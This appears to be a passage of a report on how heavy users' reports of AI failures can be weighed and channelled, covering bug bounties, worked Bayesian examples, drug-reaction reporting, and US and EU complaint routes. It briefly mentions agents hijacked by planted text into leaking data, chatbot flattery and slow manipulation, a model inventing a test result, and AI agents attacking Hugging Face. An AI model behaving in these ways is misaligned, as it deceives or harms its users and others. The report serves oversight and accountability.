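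OpenAI has paid for reports of security faults since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month it opened a second bounty, for safety problems that are not conventional security faults. Most of the kinds OpenAI (2026) lists concern agents. For example, text planted by a stranger can hijack somebody's agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for serious problems that the finder can reproduce consistently.

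The new bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI periodically runs private jailbreak bounties for particular dangers, including biological information in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers must apply to join. The announcement does not report how many people took part in the biology bounties, what they found or what OpenAI paid them. It also does not describe the people who earned the 409 security rewards.

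### Does it help to be an outsider?

The best evidence that distance from a field can help comes from contests in science rather than AI. InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems, most of which their own laboratories have tried and failed to solve. Anyone can enter, and the companies judge the solutions without knowing who wrote them. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from 26 companies, with prizes averaging about $30,000. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems.

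Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses, including 39 from winners. Each person rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). The researchers report that each step away from the field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after allowing for hours spent, familiarity with similar problems, and differences between those who submitted a solution and those who only read the problem. In one case, a company's toxicologists could not explain an abnormality they had observed, and a specialist in the structure of protein crystals solved the problem with methods routine in her field.

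The effect is small, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. The outsiders were not laypeople, since 65% of respondents had PhDs and the average distance was only 2.9. The researchers suspect that the advantage would reverse at greater distances, but people who felt completely out of their depth did not enter. Effort mattered too, as winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others.

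Solving one of these problems is also different from noticing a failure in an AI system. By the time InnoCentive published a problem, the company that needed the solution had already noticed the problem, described it in two or three pages and decided what would count as a solution. A user who suspects that a chatbot has changed has no such description or criteria. The companies had usually tried their own specialists' methods first, so the contests contained many problems on which those methods fail. This gave people with other methods a better chance than they would normally have. Noticing a failure also often depends on knowing what is normal, so outsiders can be at a disadvantage. A newcomer to Claude Code in March 2026 could not have known that it used to read more files before each edit.

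Jeppesen and Lakhani's result is therefore more relevant to breaking a safeguard or tracing the cause of a known fault, where the goal is clear and a fresh method may help.

### Failures that bounties do not pay for

Bounty rules favour faults that the finder can reproduce reliably. OpenAI pays for an attack that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time would not qualify, although someone who tried it on ten people would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once. These rules are reasonable because someone has to check every report. Wang and colleagues note that a flood of worthless AI-written reports in 2025 greatly increased reviewers' workload.

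Users often have to diagnose part of a fault before they can reproduce it. A user who noticed Claude Code's forgetfulness in the spring of 2026, but didn't connect it with leaving sessions idle, could easily have failed to demonstrate it to anyone. A bounty with strict rules may therefore reject much of what heavy users have noticed.

Bounties also usually pay only the first person to report a fault. This saves money, but it discourages later reports that would help the company judge how common the fault is. Scoring rules can also discourage people from looking for some harms. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the Algorithmic Justice League objected that this steered contestants away from harms to small groups such as trans people.

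*FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that many AI bounties focus on security and leave out bias, fairness and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that even the companies with the clearest policies may exclude some AI faults. However, four companies' policies also accept kinds of fault that nobody has listed in advance.

Neither OpenAI's list nor any of the five bias programmes that Kucenko and colleagues describe mentions sycophancy or slow manipulation, though another company's bounty may. The closest was Humane Intelligence's 2024 contest, which had a category for false or invented answers that could mislead the user. OpenAI also considers unlisted problems case by case, if they lead directly to harm and the finder can suggest a specific fix. Someone reporting flattery might be able to show direct harm but would have trouble suggesting a specific fix. After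 winning Twitter's contest, Kulynych said that many harms result from a system's design rather than from a mistake. A company that trains a model to please people so that they come back may not see its flattery as a bug to fix.

Some bounties for sycophancy could still require reproducible failures. For example, a company could pay for two prompts that differ only in whether the user claims to have written an essay, if the model's assessment of the essay changed in most of twenty attempts. Slow manipulation would be much harder to cover. The evidence might be six months of conversations and a gradual change in one person's beliefs, and nobody can restore that person's original state of mind and repeat the six months.

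## How much weight should a heavy user's report carry?

A user's report of a fault can be useful before anyone has reproduced the fault, even though a bug bounty sensibly pays nothing if the company's engineers cannot reproduce it. The report is testimony, and the person who receives it has to decide how far to believe it and what to do about it.

### A worked example

The weight of a report depends on how much more often people make such reports when something is wrong than when nothing is. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a coding assistant breaks in 2% of weeks, and that complaints surge in 80% of the weeks when it breaks and 10% of the weeks when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 weeks, it breaks in 20, and complaints surge in 16 of those. They also surge in 98 of the 980 normal weeks. So when complaints surge, the chance that the assistant has broken is 16 in 114, or about 14%. That is seven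 times the usual chance, but the assistant is still probably working normally.

Suppose a user then sends in logs of a failure that engineers can reproduce, and such logs turn up 20 times as often in bad weeks as in normal ones. That gives the logs a likelihood ratio of 20. The surge had a likelihood ratio of 8, which raised the odds of a bad week from 2:98 to 16:98. The logs raise them to 320:98, a chance of about 77%. Even reproducible logs are not conclusive, because the failure may be an old one that nobody had reported before.

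The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the product had a 10% chance of breaking each week, the surge alone would raise the probability that it had broken to 47%. Anthropic made its three harmful changes to Claude Code within about six weeks in the spring of 2026, so 2% may be too low a starting figure for a product that changes so often.

Complaints are also much better evidence of a fault than of its cause. If a server bug and a secret decision to save computing power would make users complain equally often, even ten thousand complaints are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

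### When complaints copy one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the product broke. Suppose complaints also surge on a second forum. If its members noticed the problem for themselves, another ratio of 8 raises the chance from 14% to 57%. But if they mostly repost what they read on the first forum, the second surge might follow the first in 95% of bad weeks and 90% of normal ones. The ratio is barely above 1, so the chance rises only to about 15%. A developer who mistook the reposts for independent reports would wrongly conclude that the product had probably broken.

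Careful records can mislead in a similar way if many people look for a decline. Suppose that 100 users compare this week's errors with last month's, and that each has a 2% probability of finding a striking increase by chance. In 87% of normal weeks, at least one of them will find such an increase and post about it (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Even if someone always finds one when there is a fault, the post raises the probability of a fault only from 14% to about 16%. Running the same tasks again helps, because a chance result seldom repeats.

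### Does it matter that the user is a heavy user?

A person can be good at noticing faults without their complaints being strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heavy user complains in 60% of bad weeks and 20% of normal weeks, while a light user complains in 6% of bad weeks and 1% of normal weeks. The heavy user catches ten times as many faults, but their complaint has a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 6 for the light user's, so the developer should give the light user's complaint more weight.

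However, the heavy user's silence is more informative. It lowers the chance that something broke from 2% to 1%, whereas the light user's silence hardly changes it. A developer that wants to know whether an update went well could therefore learn a lot by asking heavy users who have not complained.

None of the studies of frequent users measured how often they complain in weeks when the model works well and in weeks when it doesn't. A developer could estimate this from its records by matching each person's past complaints to faults it later confirmed. A history of accurate complaints would be a better reason to believe someone than the hours they spend with the product.

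### Defer, check, or treat everyone alike

A company could defer to heavy users, treat their reports as leads to check, or give those reports no special weight.

Deferring to heavy users is faster than investigating. Users suffer from a fault for as long as the company investigates, and restoring an old version is sometimes easy. But in the example above, a company that restored the old version after every surge would be wrong about six times out of seven. Heavy users also disagree with one another, and some may want a fault back, as people who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery might. Táíwò's criticism of deference also suggests that the company would mostly defer to those with the most influence.

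Giving heavy users' reports no extra weight is fairer than it may sound. Heavy users meet more faults and probably report more of them, so a plain count already favours them. Weighting their reports by hours of use would count those hours twice. The drawback of a plain count is that a fault confined to very long sessions could ruin the work of a few hundred people and barely change the total.

The case for treating heavy users' reports as leads draws on an argument about how to investigate oppression. A Cardiff University post describes an inquirer who knows nothing about two informants except that one belongs to an oppressed group. Members of the group tend to know more about oppression, so asking the member gives a better chance of a right answer than picking someone at random, even if, as Dror argued, their advantage is only contingent.

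By the same reasoning, a company that suspects a fault in long coding sessions should start with people who code all day. The post's argument implies that once the company knows more about these people, it should rely mostly on what each has experienced rather than on which group they belong to. If two people both use Claude Code for 50 hours a week but only one leaves sessions idle and resumes them, the company should ask that person about the bug that deleted the model's reasoning.

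Comparing people who were affected with people who were not can sometimes reveal the cause, a point also accepted in the post's reply to a reader. A report from a heavy user who sees nothing wrong can therefore help too. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in 2025, customers who reached Claude through Google were almost unaffected, which was a clue to where the fault was.

Checking takes time, and the company decides which leads to follow, so it can promise to look into a complaint and then do nothing. If it follows only heavy users' leads, it will find mainly the failures that heavy users encounter. Still, the company can investigate a report without first deciding whether to believe it.

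Suppose a check takes one day's work and always shows whether there is a fault, restoring the old version takes twelve days, and leaving a real fault in place leads to twenty days' work. Finding a fault then saves only eight days, because the company still has to restore the old version, so a check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above one in eight, or 12.5%. Restoring the old version without a check is better than doing nothing only if the chance is above 60%. The surge alone puts the chance at 14%, which is just enough to justify a check but not a restoration. With the reproducible logs, the chance is 77%, so restoring immediately is better than doing nothing, but checking first takes less work on average, about ten days compared with twelve. For most failures, checking is the best of the three policies. The main exception is how a conversation felt to the user, which the company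 cannot check.

### What patients add to doctors' reports

Drug regulators have long weighed reports from the public. Britain set up its Yellow Card Scheme in 1965, after thalidomide was found to cause birth defects, so that health professionals could report suspected reactions to medicines. Patients have been able to report directly since October 2005, according to Avery's *Evaluation of patient reporting to the Yellow Card System*.

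*Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of 5,180 patients' reports with 20,949 from professionals over the next two years. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. About the same proportion of each group's reports were serious, but the groups tended to report different drugs and reactions. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, concluded that patients' reports added value, partly because they described how a reaction had affected the person's life.

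Patients also report reactions that professionals leave out. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* summarises a review which found that about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. Some of those may not have been caused by the drug, so the figure may overstate how many drug reactions patients discovered. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* reports that patients in the Netherlands made a distinct contribution on drug substitution, where a patient switches from one version of a medicine to another. A ChatGPT subscriber who notices that a different model is answering is in a similar position.

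Professionals' reports have their own strengths. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting*, a study of reactions to anti-inflammatory drugs in older people, found that professionals reported kidney failure and bleeding much more often, while patients more often reported pain and fatigue. Patients also named fewer of the medicines involved, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the reaction. Similarly, the cause of a chatbot's bad answer is harder to identify if the user doesn't mention that the chatbot was connected to six outside tools.

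Regulators need other information to make use of reports about drug reactions. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour* explains that a Yellow Card report does not establish that the drug caused the reaction. Investigators also consider when the person took the drug, whether the effect is biologically plausible, what else they were taking and what illness they had. The study used prescribing data to turn the number of reports into a rate. Without such data, a popular drug looks dangerous simply because many people take it, just as a popular chatbot attracts many complaints.

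Publicity also distorts the reports. Safety warnings and bad press prompt more people to report a drug. This effect, called notoriety bias, is the medical counterpart of complaints that spread between forums. At other times, most reactions go unreported. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives estimates that only 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of non-serious ones are reported to the British scheme. To limit noise, the scheme asks for reports on established medicines only if the reaction is serious or unexpected.

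These studies compared patients with professionals, not long-term patients with people who had just started a drug, and none concerned AI. They support listening to users, but not to heavy users in particular. Unlike drug regulators, who can't rerun a patient's illness, AI developers can rerun a saved conversation. But an AI product may change before a second report arrives, while a medicine stays the same for years as reports accumulate.

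### Where a user can send a report

The quickest way to report a failure is the product's feedback button, which is most useful when it sends the conversation and the user's explanation along with the rating. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add early trials with volunteers, which let people object before a full release. But volunteers are probably keener on the product than most customers, and because they know something has changed, they may imagine differences.

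Both routes leave the developer in charge of what happens next. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more formal system for outsiders who find flaws in AI models, with standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. The last proposal matters because competing models may share the same flaw. A standard form would help heavy users most if it asked for details they tend to leave out, such as the product version and settings. Legal protection would matter less to them, since people who run into failures during ordinary work have seldom broken any rules.

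Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incident reports, and that New York's new AI safety law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and requiring better documentation of conflicts of interest.

### What the law lets users report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, lets the public report "critical safety incidents", and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for confidential reports. But the law's definition sets a very high threshold, covering events such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Flattery and a decline in code quality fall far below it. Pho's *California’s first AI safety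 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify.

The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also treats the public's reports differently from developers'. The state's emergency office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, which an ordinary user would rarely know. It need not ask for the conversation. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a user cannot use that law to find out whether others have reported the same thing. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, but only for incidents it has reviewed.

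California may widen the scheme. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that include more incident reporting, though these are not yet law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and specify which data developers must keep. Rules on data retention would also help users, because nobody can check a complaint about a past session once the logs are gone.

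*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes federal guidance, published in October 2026, that addresses similar issues. The guidance recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes. But it is voluntary, and it concerns agents in training and evaluation, where there are usually no customers to notice problems.

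In the European Union, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act may complain. Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires authorities to take such complaints into account when they supervise the market. This is close to treating reports as leads, because the authorities must consider a complaint but don't have to accept it.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets individuals complain directly to the EU's AI Office. They must give their names and describe a breach of the Act, so reporting that a system has got worse is not enough. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the tool covers systems built into the largest online platforms and AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which presumably include ChatGPT and Claude. Complaints about most other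 systems go to national authorities, which may not exist yet. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not named its supervisors, which left citizens with no real way to complain about an unlabelled deepfake.

Of the failures in this report's scope, European law covers manipulation best, but users can raise only part of it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that authorities now enforce a ban on certain manipulative systems, and that makers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation. A user could complain about a system that falls under the ban. But the model makers' broader duties come under Articles 53 to 55, which the public form excludes. A separate route for those articles is open only to companies that build products on somebody else's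 model, so a heavy everyday user cannot use either route to complain that a chatbot's maker neglected the risk.

### Can automated analysis replace users' reports?

Developers can also study conversations without waiting for anyone to complain. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and software groups conversations that are similar in one of these features. Staff can then start with a broad category, such as writing assistance, and narrow it to help with writing a dark comedy.

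Such a system covers people who would never file a report, and it does not favour those with large followings. It can also count how often something happens across all the conversations it reads, which no individual user can do. A developer could compare this week's figures with last month's instead of relying on anyone's memory. With enough weeks of data, the developer could replace the invented percentages in the worked example with real ones.

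Clio may still miss rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such systems might leak private information, reports that Clio protects privacy by removing groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50. If a failure affects 1 in 100,000 conversations, an analysis of a million will contain about ten cases. With a limit of 50, Clio would remove them even if it grouped them together. Lowering the limit would reveal more failures, but also more about the users who encountered them.

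Grouping by topic can also scatter examples of a fault that affects every topic. Staff can sort the groups by other features, such as the number of turns, but they need a suspicion to know which feature to choose, and a user's report can give them one. The report also includes the conversation itself, which a privacy-preserving summary omits by design and which Anthropic's engineers often lacked in 2025 because of the company's privacy rules.

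A model that reads a transcript can't see facts that never entered the conversation. A bookkeeping script may look correct to it but fail at the end of the tax year because of a rule the user never mentioned. A user may thank the chatbot for advice and, a month later, regret following it, which is why the study of disempowerment in Claude's conversations could usually measure only the potential for harm. The model reading the transcript may also share the weaknesses of the model it is checking and approve a wrong answer for the same mistaken reason.

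Sometimes the developer has no conversations to analyse. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, have trouble observing incidents. When such a model flatters its user or invents a test result, the developer will probably find out only if the user or someone else who saw the conversation reports it.
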